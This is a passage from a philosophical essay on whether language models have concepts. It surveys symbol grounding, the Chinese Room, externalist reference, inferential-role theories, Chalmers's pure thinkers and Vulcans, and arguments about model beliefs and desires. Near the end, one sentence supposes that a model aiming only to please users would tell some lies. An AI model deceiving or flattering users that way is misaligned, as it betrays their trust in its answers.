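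GRIEF is harder to separate from care, because grief is one way of caring about something. A reader to whom nothing mattered could learn that people don't accept gifts in exchange for dead sons, and could predict what the farmer and the snake would do next, but it could not compare the farmer's loss with any of its own. It would lack the concept GRIEF if a thinker needs an example from its own life to know what a word like "loss" is about. Otherwise it would have the concept, but only in the way that someone born without a sense of smell has the concept LAVENDER.

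## The view that words need a tie to the world or to a speaker's intentions

A language model might lack concepts even if thinking required no emotion. It learned the word "lavender" from sentences that also contained words like "purple", "soap" and "scent", and it learned those words from other sentences. If nothing connects any of these words to a plant, a color or a smell, it is hard to see how the model could think about lavender. The model seems to lack grounding, which is whatever connects a word or internal state to what it is about, beyond its links to other words. Some philosophers look for the missing connection in the speaker instead, and hold that a string of letters has meaning only if whoever produced it meant something by it.

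### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but has a book of rules they can read. In the version given by *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), the room also contains baskets of Chinese characters. When strings of characters come in, the person looks up which characters to send back. A Chinese speaker outside takes the result for a perfect conversation, even though the person inside understands none of it. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shapes, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

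One reply is that the person is only part of the room, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle denied this, since he could carry out the whole program himself and still not understand a word. Another reply is to add cameras and microphones. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle answered that these would supply "just more Chinese". Other critics thought that neural networks would do better than rule books. Searle also imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people following rules, according to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), and argued that neither they nor the gym would learn what the characters mean.

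Searle's thought experiment makes it plausible that part of a system can handle symbols without understanding them, but the same is true of people, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* therefore treats Searle's argument as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols doesn't.

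In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called a version of this task the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, and not just the meanings people read into them. Suppose someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. They look up a word and find a string of characters, then look up each of those and find more characters, without ever learning what any of them mean.

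*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that the regress stops if the reader already knows enough of the defining words. To find out how many are enough, one can draw an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. If a dictionary defines an apple as a round, red fruit, arrows run from "round", "red" and "fruit" to "apple". The number needed is the size of the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, puts it at about 1,000 words, and many different sets will do. Someone who had learned such a set of Chinese words by dealing with the things they name could, in principle, learn the rest from the dictionary.

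Harnad uses the term "direct grounding" for learning through the senses and action. A child learns to recognize apples by seeing, handling and eating them, and by finding out when it has made a mistake. Indirect grounding comes from descriptions. A child who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is by being told, and a person with no sense of smell can learn a good deal about lavender in the same way. But indirect grounding works only if the learner already knows what the words in the description refer to.

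A text-only language model has no direct grounding, so in Harnad's view it can't have indirect grounding either. A child who knows horses can learn something from the model's explanation of zebras, but that explanation is no more grounded for the model than a definition is for a dictionary. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they train on text that people have already given meaning.

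Harnad admits that his view leaves it puzzling how ungrounded models do so well. One of his "hunches" is that sentences partly resemble what they describe, and that this resemblance becomes useful in a very large body of text. He also separates grounding from feeling. He thinks that understanding a sentence feels like something and that language models lack this feeling too, but he says nobody knows why a fully grounded robot would need it as well. His case against text-only models would therefore stand even if feeling turned out to be irrelevant to thought.

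The demand for direct contact suits some words better than others. Harnad exempts words like "if", which have a use but don't refer to anything. PRIME NUMBER is also a hard case, because nobody learns to recognize primes through the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) calls any demand for a link to the outside world a myth. It compares grounding the word "cat" in the world to putting a real cat in every dictionary, which wouldn't help anyone read the definition. The comparison does show that pointing isn't enough, since someone who points at a cat might mean the animal, its color or the sofa beneath it. But it doesn't count against Harnad's view, which requires the learner to be able to tell cats from other things and act accordingly.

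### The octopus that joined a conversation

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding objection to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighboring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one castaway in place of the other.

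Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away when the conversation turned to concrete things it had never perceived. For example, it wouldn't know what to say if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe that language models now often answer questions like this plausibly. The octopus argument has therefore failed as a prediction of what a system can learn to say from text alone.

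The octopus story also contained a claim about meaning that doesn't depend on the forecast. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. Even then, many people feel that the octopus isn't telling anybody anything about coconuts, and that the castaways supply all the meaning. If the octopus's messages are empty, the reason can't be that it has nothing at stake, because it is a living animal that can starve or be eaten. The grounding objection is therefore independent of the enactive one, and wouldn't be answered just by giving a language model a body that could fail.

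### Borrowing reference from other people

The octopus story assumes that someone who has never come across coconuts can't talk about them. Externalists about reference deny this, because they hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, mainly the word's history in the speaker's community. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) applies this view to language models.

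They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It wrongly said that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel proved. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Luke has never met Peano, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantive belief about him, which is false. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't be saying anything about anyone, because the marks would have no such history.

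Externalists have similar examples for general terms. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they are wrong, so "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it. They rely on experts to know the difference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. Before anybody knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" and still have been talking about different liquids.

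A language model learns from strings of words that already have such histories. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if the model produces Luke's sentence about Peano, its lack of contact with Peano is no reason to deny that "Peano" refers to him, because Luke had no contact with him either. On their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant way. They think its ordinary use of language is some evidence that it does, but they have no decisive argument. They also leave aside whether the model itself refers to Peano or only its words do.

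Their last example is Izzy, who is kept from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to converse, and eventually writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would think he had joined the community and was talking about the chamber. The example is persuasive, but although Izzy, like a language model, has no senses to connect his words to the world, he is also a human being who presumably wants to get out. Some of our confidence that he means what he writes may come from that.

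### Whether words need somebody who means them

According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some implicit intention of this kind may be necessary, but it would have to be one that small children can have, and they leave open whether language models can have it too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they can't:

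1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

To support (1), they imagine that Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. Intentions also settle who "she" is in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", and whether "There is something in the boot" is about a car or, as it would be in Canada, footwear.

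These examples show that a speaker's intention determines which of the meanings a community has already given a word applies. They don't show that a word means nothing without an intention behind it. The word might be ambiguous instead, and a sentence like "97 is a prime number" has little ambiguity to resolve. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker's intention is also needed to determine the language. An externalist can answer that the model's history determines it, since the text the model learned from was in English and not in some language that nobody has ever spoken.

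One of their own cases also makes a strong form of (1) harder to defend. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. They agree that her word then gets its meaning from what the earlier speaker intended. So a person can use a word meaningfully without knowing what it means on that occasion, as long as she defers to someone who does. Whether a language model can defer remains in dispute.

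The case for (2) rests mostly on how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that programs cut text into tokens that may not be meaningful units, and that "bat" gets the same vector whether it is an animal or a piece of wood. The same kind of network can also process images or protein sequences, so they doubt that a model can register that it is processing language. They hold that training gives a model, at most, beliefs about which tokens go together and an intention to predict the next one. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train goes, whereas a model, they argue, has only stored statistics about tokens.

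The point about vectors is true only of the first step, because later layers adjust the vector for "bat" to its context, as they do with "class". Those layers can also combine the pieces of a word that the program has split. It also doesn't matter much that the same kind of network can process proteins, since what a particular network's states are about would depend on what it learned from and how it uses them. The claim that a model can only have beliefs about tokens rests on the redescription fallacy of using a model's training task to infer what it learned.

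On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita implicitly intends to say that a flying mammal is stuck in the window if she says it because she has that thought, which is built from her concept of the animal. A language model lacks such intentions only if no thoughts or concepts explain its words in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models can't acquire concepts from their training data, or at least that nobody has explained how they could. Their argument relies on this claim, so it can't be independent evidence that models lack concepts. If researchers found internal states that stood for the animal and led the model to write "bat", that would be evidence against (2).

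Defenders of this view also have to explain why people learn so much from text that they say means nothing. Some answer that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it, which gives it what they call "ersatz meaning". If a chatbot is asked whether any mammals can fly and replies that a bat can, we take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant and likely to teach us something. This explains how we choose a reading, but not why chatbot text, unlike the trails ants leave in sand, so often has a reading that is both true and relevant.

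Perhaps their most interesting argument is about a language they call English*, which has the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on English* would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs, so meaning seems to make no difference to what the model does. But Putnam made the same point about people with his Twin Earth example. People on the two planets could be exactly alike inside their heads and still talk about different liquids, and nobody concludes that their words are meaningless. It is also doubtful that a community could keep all the patterns of English while talking about something else, because many of those patterns come from the things people talk about.

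### What would make an internal state about something

If externalists are right, a model's words can refer even if nothing inside the model stands for anything. That would be little evidence that the model has concepts, since concepts are supposed to be components of the thinker's own thought. Coelho Mollo and Millière address the harder question of whether a model's internal vectors can be about things in the world even if no one interprets them. They first distinguish five things that people call grounding, which the table illustrates with "lavender".

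| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation of lavender to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Lavender, the plant itself |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, smells and movements |
| Relational | Other words, such as "purple" and "shrub" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "lavender" |
| Epistemic | Facts in a database or similar store |

They argue that only referential grounding answers the original question. The other kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves open what makes the second one about anything. They reject Harnad's own solution because sensory images have the same problem. A stored picture of a purple shrub needs something to make it a picture of lavender, and Dummett made a similar point about the mental image of a cat. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they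 allow.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. They accept the usual requirements that an internal state carry information about its object and that the system use this information, and they add that carrying the information must be the state's function, which it gets from a history of selection or learning. This explains how a state can be wrong. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform that function. Certain cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent what is there when an optical illusion makes them respond where there is no edge. Selection is enough on this account to make error possible, and learning within a single system can be a form of selection. Enactivists instead trace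 the possibility of error to a living being's stake in its own survival.

Language models can get information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is also indirect. It is harder to establish that a model's states have the function of carrying information about the world, because their obvious function is to predict tokens, and a prediction can be checked against the text alone.

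Their main answer relies on the training after pretraining, in which people rank the model's replies. Suppose the judges prefer the more accurate of two replies. If one says lavender is a shrub and the other says it is a fungus, the first is better because lavender is a shrub, not because of how the sentence is worded. Training preserves internal states that help the model get such things right, and those states thereby acquire the function of tracking facts about lavender. The model can still make mistakes, since a state may fail to perform its function.

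The process probably selects some states that track the world and some that track the judges' opinions, since judges reward what they believe. But parents also correct children according to their own beliefs, and a child who learns "dog" this way ends up with a word for dogs, not for whatever its parents call dogs. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has objected that it would be odd if such a minor procedure gave models' words their meaning, when pretraining is what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate matters, and that some very simple animals have states that represent things.

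Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes descriptions. In their best example, researchers trained a network only on records of moves in the board game Othello, and it came to track the state of the board. But Othello has fixed rules and few pieces, and they expect the argument to apply to ordinary text only in limited areas.

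On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that a model trained only to match pictures with captions has referential grounding, because matching is its only standard of success. Attaching a language model to a robot adds no grounding unless the model learns from what the robot does. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* takes the more common view that text-only models lack understanding because they are ungrounded, and that adding other kinds of input gives them a shallow understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that understanding takes more than reference, and if so, the two positions are compatible. They say that edge-detecting cells don't understand edges, and they don't claim that language models understand anything.

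### Which disputes are about reference

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by whether models have inferential semantics, which is a matter of inferential role, and whether they have referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to the world. He finds five positions in the literature.

| Position | Inference | Reference | Where reference comes from |
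|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Syntax only | No | No | – |
| 2. Inference only | Yes | No | – |
| 3. Matching structure | Yes | Yes | The model's internal organization resembles that of the world |
| 4. Shared history | Yes | Yes | The model is part of a chain of communication |
| 5. Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | The feedback |

Searle holds the first position, as do Bender and Koller. Mandelkern and Linzen hold the fourth. Søgaard assigns Coelho Mollo and Millière to the fifth, which fits their main argument but not their later suggestion that pretraining can sometimes be enough.

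Only the first two positions disagree about inference, and Søgaard suspects that their disagreement is largely verbal. Models are too small to memorize most of their training text, so they must have learned something general about what follows from what, and people who call this "syntax" may not dispute the facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, however, seem to disagree about more than the word "syntax". They argue that a model doesn't mean *and* by "and" even if it always infers correctly, because an electrical circuit can have the same structure without being about anything.

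The remaining disputes are about reference, and there is evidence for the third position. The vectors that models learn for different languages are arranged so similarly that researchers can align them and extract a bilingual dictionary without supplying any translations. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* reports that a language model's conceptual space can often be aligned with one based on perception, and that models have learned to caption images with no change to their internal representations. Søgaard concludes that models have at least "weak" referential semantics, a relation to representations of the world, which may fall short of a relation to the world itself. Harnad could fairly reply that the people who connected the images to the model provided the grounding.

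Søgaard objects that the fourth position is too broad. If training on human text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow periods would count as understanding language. Against the fifth position, he imagines a model already so good at conversation that training on feedback leaves its weights unchanged. The versions before and after training would be identical, but on this view only one of them would understand language, and only some of the copies people later made of them would.

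Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if a randomly initialized network happened to have exactly the weights of a trained model, its states would at first be about nothing, because they would have no history. This is consistent, and many philosophers say the same of a human duplicate that lightning creates in a swamp. But the two networks would give the same answers and go through the same internal steps, so referential grounding makes no difference to what either can do. If having a concept is supposed to explain what a thinker can do, it must involve more than referential grounding.

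Søgaard prefers a sixth position, on which models have both kinds of semantics and reference can come from internal structure as well as from history. Color words might get their reference mainly from structure, since colors have a rich pattern of similarities to each other, whereas the reference of a name like "Peano" depends on who was originally given the name.

The Peano example also shows that reference may require very little of a speaker. Luke's word refers to Peano, but he could do almost nothing with the thought that someone is Peano. Similarly, a person who can't tell elms from beeches has at best a thin concept of either. A language model's "grief" may refer to grief in the same way, because people who grieved wrote about it. That would make the model's sentences about grief true or false, but it wouldn't settle whether the model has the concept GRIEF. The model can do much more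 with "grief" than Luke can with "Peano", however, since it can give a great many correct conclusions from the statement that Anna is grieving.

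## The view that the right role in reasoning is enough

According to one family of theories, having a concept is being able to reason with it, for example by drawing the right conclusions from the statement that Anna is grieving. A thinker would then need senses or feelings only if it couldn't reason correctly without them. The premise that conceptual thought requires an affective life would therefore be false unless reasoning itself requires one.

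### The parrot that says "red"

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed a theory of this kind in the 1950s, and Robert Brandom has since built on it. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom explains it with a parrot. Suppose a trainer teaches the parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it picks out red things exactly as well as a person can. But it doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "colored" or as ruling out "green". The noise therefore means nothing to the parrot, although people can draw conclusions from it, as they do from the reading on a gauge.

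Sellars held that observing something takes two abilities, responding reliably to it and making that response as a move in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". Iron has the first ability, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and so does a thermostat, which responds to temperature. Someone who says "That's red" also makes a claim that can support other claims and may need support itself. On this view, having the concept RED means having a practical grasp of its inferential role, which a parrot trained to say "That's red" lacks.

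The parrot is alive, sees colors and presumably feels pain, but none of this gives it the concept of red. Brandom distinguishes sentience, which parrots share with people, from sapience, the kind of awareness that involves applying concepts. On his reading of Sellars's account of knowledge, it makes no essential difference whether something that merely responds to red things is a feeling animal or a machine.

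This standard makes it hard to credit animals and infants with concepts, because Sellars equated grasping a concept with mastering the use of a word. It seems to favor language models, which use words well, but one of its conditions counts against a model trained only on text. In Brandom's summary, moves from sentence to sentence are "empty" unless the speaker can also respond to the world with sentences. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* agrees that even an inferential theory has to tie meanings to some interaction with the world. The parrot can say "red" when it sees red things but can't move from that to other sentences, while a text-only model can make those moves but can't see anything red. A model that accepts images can do both, so it meets this condition if what it does with sentences counts as inference.

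The condition applies to a language as a whole, not to each word in it. Sellars allowed for theoretical concepts, which people can apply only by inference. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives QUARK and PRIME NUMBER as examples of concepts with no direct basis in perception. It describes their relations to other concepts as exactly what a system can learn from text.

### PRIME NUMBER by this standard

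Brandom's account of what it takes to grasp a concept looks like this for the claim that 97 is prime:

- **What follows from it:** If 97 divides the product of two numbers, it divides at least one of them.
- **What supports it:** None of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 97. These are the only primes that need checking, because if 97 had smaller factors, one of them would be no bigger than √97, which is about 9.8.
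- **What it rules out:** 97 can't be the number of chairs in a hall with several equal rows of several chairs each.

A parrot that had learned to squawk "prime" at the right numerals would know none of this, even if it never made a mistake, and neither would a person who had only memorized a list of primes. Asking about a number with exactly three divisors is a good way to tell such a person from someone who has the concept. The number must be the square of a prime, such as 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to give the number, so if there is an odd number of them, one must be paired with itself. Someone with the concept can follow this argument and use it to find the next such number after 49, which is 121.

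Current language models can give all these conclusions and explain them. Nothing in the test involves feeling. A mathematician may love prime numbers, but that love doesn't support any conclusion about 97. If the concept PRIME NUMBER is nothing more than its role in reasoning, then a system that really reasons this way has the concept, whatever else it lacks.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye objected that an electrical circuit can have the structure of "and" without meaning anything by it, and a model might likewise print the right conclusions about 97 without really drawing them. Examining what happens in the model between the question and the answer helps to address this objection.

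### Relations among internal states

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from how the internal state that stands for it interacts with other internal states. To tell what a language model means, one therefore has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Knowing its training data, architecture and training task is not enough.

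Their main example is a postage stamp. A country could print its stamps on clear glass, make them too small to see, or make them bigger than a house for very large packages. Most people have never considered such stamps but would recognize them as stamps, so they can't have learned the word as a list of the things it refers to. They know roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. Similarly, the equation f = m × a in physics relates force to mass and acceleration, and people can think with it even if they have little idea what mass ultimately is.

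Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach these relations because people used their concepts to write it. They compare a language model to someone who works out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. They also mention a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a changing system with many dimensions from a record of a single quantity over time. This shows that limited data can contain a lot of information about the structure of its source, but not how much of human thought one can recover from text.

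A more basic problem, which Goldstein and Levinstein raise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), is that the same pattern of relations can fit different things. For example, suppose someone swaps 2 and 3 wherever they occur in a number's prime factors, so that 12 (2 × 2 × 3) becomes 18 (3 × 3 × 2). Every true statement about which numbers multiply to give which others remains true, so a system that knew only about multiplication couldn't tell 2 from 3. It could if it also knew about addition, because 1 + 1 is 2 and not 3. The swap doesn't affect the concept PRIME, since it turns primes only into primes. More relations can thus leave fewer interpretations, but it's an open question whether relations alone could ever single out lavender.

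Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others, and they say the same of color and valence. On this account, a model could have the full concept of a prime number but an incomplete concept of grief. Similarly, the word "water" was meaningful before people knew that water was H₂O, and the discovery enriched the concept they already had. Piantadosi and Hill expect models to improve in the same gradual way, and think that the richest understanding may require experience of acting in surroundings like ours.

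*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of researchers who build language systems, taken before chatbots became common. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### A thinker that has never sensed anything

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) challenges an argument similar to the one about affect. According to this argument, language models have no genuine thought because genuine thought requires sensory capacities and they have none. Chalmers mainly disputes the premise that thought requires senses. His counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images.

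The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his sight blocked and his limbs apart so that they couldn't feel one another. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed. The floating man isn't a perfect example, because he has senses that he merely can't use. Chalmers starts with a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes. The argument then goes as follows:

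1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, at least at first sight.
2. If we can conceive of something at first sight, it is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. There is no good reason of this kind in the case of pure thinkers.
4. So pure thinkers are possible, and thought doesn't require senses.

Most of Chalmers's argument concerns (3). We would have a reason to reject pure thinkers, for example, if we discovered that all thinking depends on some hidden process that itself needs senses. Chalmers considers theories that connect thought with sensory images, the environment, tools, the body and physical action, and replies that each has a weak and a strong form. He finds it plausible that *some* thought depends on these things, since the concept RED may well be partly made of sensory representations, but much less plausible that *all* thought does, with arithmetic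 the obvious exception. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argues that human concepts have a sensory basis, allows that AI systems might have concepts without one. The same reply works against Fuchs's claim that people get their concepts from bodily experience, because this could be true of people and false of other thinkers.

Someone could still insist that what a pure thinker does isn't thinking, because the pure thinker lacks the hidden process that people have. Chalmers suggests calling it "schminking" and says that a system that schminks would be in many ways on a par with one that thinks.

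According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could think about numbers, and it could also have logical concepts, the concept of itself, and concepts such as CAUSE, PROPERTY and TRUTH. It could wonder whether anything else exists and whether that thing causes its thoughts. It couldn't fully possess RED or PAINFUL, and it could think about Barack Obama only under a description, such as "the person with certain characteristics", because nothing connects it to him. Chalmers then considers a thinker that can also understand and produce language. After reading sentences about Obama, it could think about Obama himself, as externalists would expect, though its grasp of sensory concepts would remain partial.

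This argument counts pain and other bodily sensations as senses, so the pure thinker has none of the bodily feelings that James took emotions to be. In a note, Chalmers mentions a case even closer to the dispute about affect. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel imagined Zoe, a mathematical genius who has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotional experience. Zoe isn't a pure thinker, since she had sensory experiences in the past and still processes information from her senses. But if she is possible, a person can do mathematics without any emotional experience.

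Enactivists are unlikely to accept (1). They can say that people who think they are imagining a pure thinker are imagining a machine that prints proofs and calling it a thinker out of habit. Chalmers admits that his case is a brisk overview, not a decisive argument. But an opponent still has to explain why thinking about the number two would require a sense of smell or a body, and most theories of embodied thought don't.

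Chalmers says he hasn't argued that language models can think, only that a lack of senses doesn't prevent it. The pure thinkers he describes are conscious, and language models may not be. Thought may also require a living body or an intention to communicate, which language models may lack too.

### Vulcans

In his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, named after the *Star Trek* species. A philosophical Vulcan is conscious but never experiences happiness, suffering, pleasure, pain or any other good or bad feeling. It can see and hear, and it may have "a stream of conscious thought about all sorts of complex issues". It may also want to advance science or raise a family.

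Chalmers invented Vulcans for an argument about ethics. He says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, and concludes that the ability to suffer can't be what makes a life matter. He assumes that Vulcans can think, so the example is evidence about concepts only to the extent that there is reason to think Vulcans are possible.

Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, argues that Vulcans are possible because many ordinary experiences seem to be neutral. A person can look at a building or think about a meeting without feeling good or bad about it, and all of a Vulcan's experiences are like that. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a being could have only neutral experiences. Some coins are counterfeit, but they couldn't all be, because there would be no real coins to imitate. Neutral thoughts might similarly depend on a mind that can feel. No known person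 settles whether Vulcans are possible. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

If Vulcans are possible, a Vulcan mathematician would have the full concept PRIME NUMBER. Its concept LAVENDER would be better than that of a text-only model or a person born without a sense of smell, because it could recognize the scent. It would lack only the pleasure of the scent, which people who dislike lavender also lack.

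GRIEF is a harder case. A Vulcan reading Aesop's fable about the farmer and the snake would have no idea what the farmer's grief felt like. But if it had raised a child and thought the child's life important, it could judge that nothing would make up for the child's death. It could also compare the farmer's loss with a loss of its own and see why the snake was right to refuse the gift. If a thinker needs an example from its own life to understand loss, the Vulcan has one, because the child mattered, even though the loss didn't hurt.

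Critics reply that a being without affect couldn't care about anything. Chalmers answers that Vulcans judge some goals to be important, pursue them and arrange their lives around them. Even if caring is defined to require feeling, Vulcans would still value things in this way. Chalmers also cites neuroscientists who find that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems and that each can occur without the other. Their findings make motivation without pleasure more plausible, though they come from brains capable of both.

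Vulcans are therefore a counterexample to the premise that conceptual thought requires an affective life if "affective life" means feeling, but not if it means functional emotion. A Vulcan whose goals direct its attention and change its behavior may have states that serve some of the functions of emotions. The example also does not show that language models have concepts, because Vulcans are conscious and have goals, and it is disputed whether either is true of language models.

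### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start with what ChatGPT does, whereas Chalmers starts with imaginary beings and asks what they could think. They treat it as an ordinary observation that ChatGPT understands and answers when someone asks it for the capital of France, like noticing that a colleague has understood a question. They then rely on general connections between mental capacities. Answering a question involves knowing something, knowing something involves believing it, and acting involves intending. They conclude that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, including beliefs and desires. They think its behavior is good evidence of mental states, whatever those turn out to be. They stress that they aren't functionalists, who hold that playing the right role is what makes something a mental state.

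Much of the book answers objections. The objection that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete" resembles the redescription fallacy. ChatGPT may be autocomplete and also something more, just as Michael Jordan is more than a basketball player. Another objection is that chatbots make strange mistakes. Cappelen and Dever respond that small children make things up, give irrelevant answers and walk away in the middle of conversations, yet nobody doubts that they have minds.

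The book calls a third kind of objection a "game of lack". The critic names something that language models lack and concludes that they can't have some mental state. The book discusses eight of these objections, which concern the lack of things such as a body, semantic grounding, well-being, and the capacity for pleasure and displeasure, which some theories consider necessary for desire. A defender can reply that models don't lack the thing, or that the mental state doesn't require it. A bolder reply reverses the argument by reasoning that if desire requires pleasure, and ChatGPT has desires, then ChatGPT must be capable of pleasure.

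The bolder reply persuades only someone who is more confident that ChatGPT has desires than that it feels no pleasure, and most people are probably more confident that it feels no pleasure. The starting point, that ChatGPT understands the question, is also open to doubt. Critics of language models deny it, and Blockhead would also name the capital of France. Cappelen and Dever complain that a critic who rules out understanding from the start is begging the question, but the critic can say the same about someone who assumes it. Their approach is more useful for showing that anyone who says language models have no concepts because they have no feelings needs to explain what feelings contribute.

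Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of the mind, list what each requires, and check whether language models have it. They ask separately whether a model represents the world and whether it has beliefs and desires about the world, because a system could do the first without the second.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations. Besides the requirements about information, use and selection that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on, they consider two more: that internal states take part in recognizable reasoning, and that the structure of those states mirrors what they represent. They find evidence that language models meet each requirement. The one about reasoning is closest to inferential theories, and one of their examples concerns the concept MOP. When people decide whether an object is a mop, they consider what it is made of and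 how someone uses it, and give less weight to what its maker intended. Experimenters gave GPT-4 short stories that varied these factors, such as one about a bundle of cloth tied to a stick, and its judgments followed much the same pattern, which a simple association between "mop" and "floor" wouldn't produce.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires. Many philosophers think that a system can't have one without the other. On this view, to want coffee is, roughly, to be disposed to do what would get you coffee if your beliefs were true, so a system that isn't disposed to do anything in particular has neither. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that language models mostly act by producing text, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. Agents that write software also look purposeful, since they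 divide a task into parts, run tests, and change the plan when it fails. But users set these agents' goals, and many sessions begin with no memory of earlier ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. Alternatively, a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different answers, some of which would then be lies.

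Whether language models can have concepts depends largely on whether concepts require beliefs and desires as well as representations. If having the concept PRIME NUMBER only requires internal states that play the right role in reasoning, the evidence about models' representations may be enough. But conceptual thought includes judging, and judging that 97 is prime normally means coming to believe it. If belief requires desire, then conceptual thought requires something like goals, and the functional version of the premise about affect regains some plausibility.

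### Answering for what one says

Brandom's own theory has a related requirement. In *Articulating Reasons*, he describes a claim as a kind of commitment. Someone who says that 97 is prime allows others to use this as a premise and takes responsibility for giving reasons for it if asked.

Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop, shows what the commitment adds. After the shop installs electric lights, John often calls a tie green and then finds in daylight that it is blue. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. His eyes respond to the tie as before, and he is still inclined to call it green, but he now declines to vouch for that claim. He has the concept GREEN partly because he can tell the difference between vouching for the claim and holding back.

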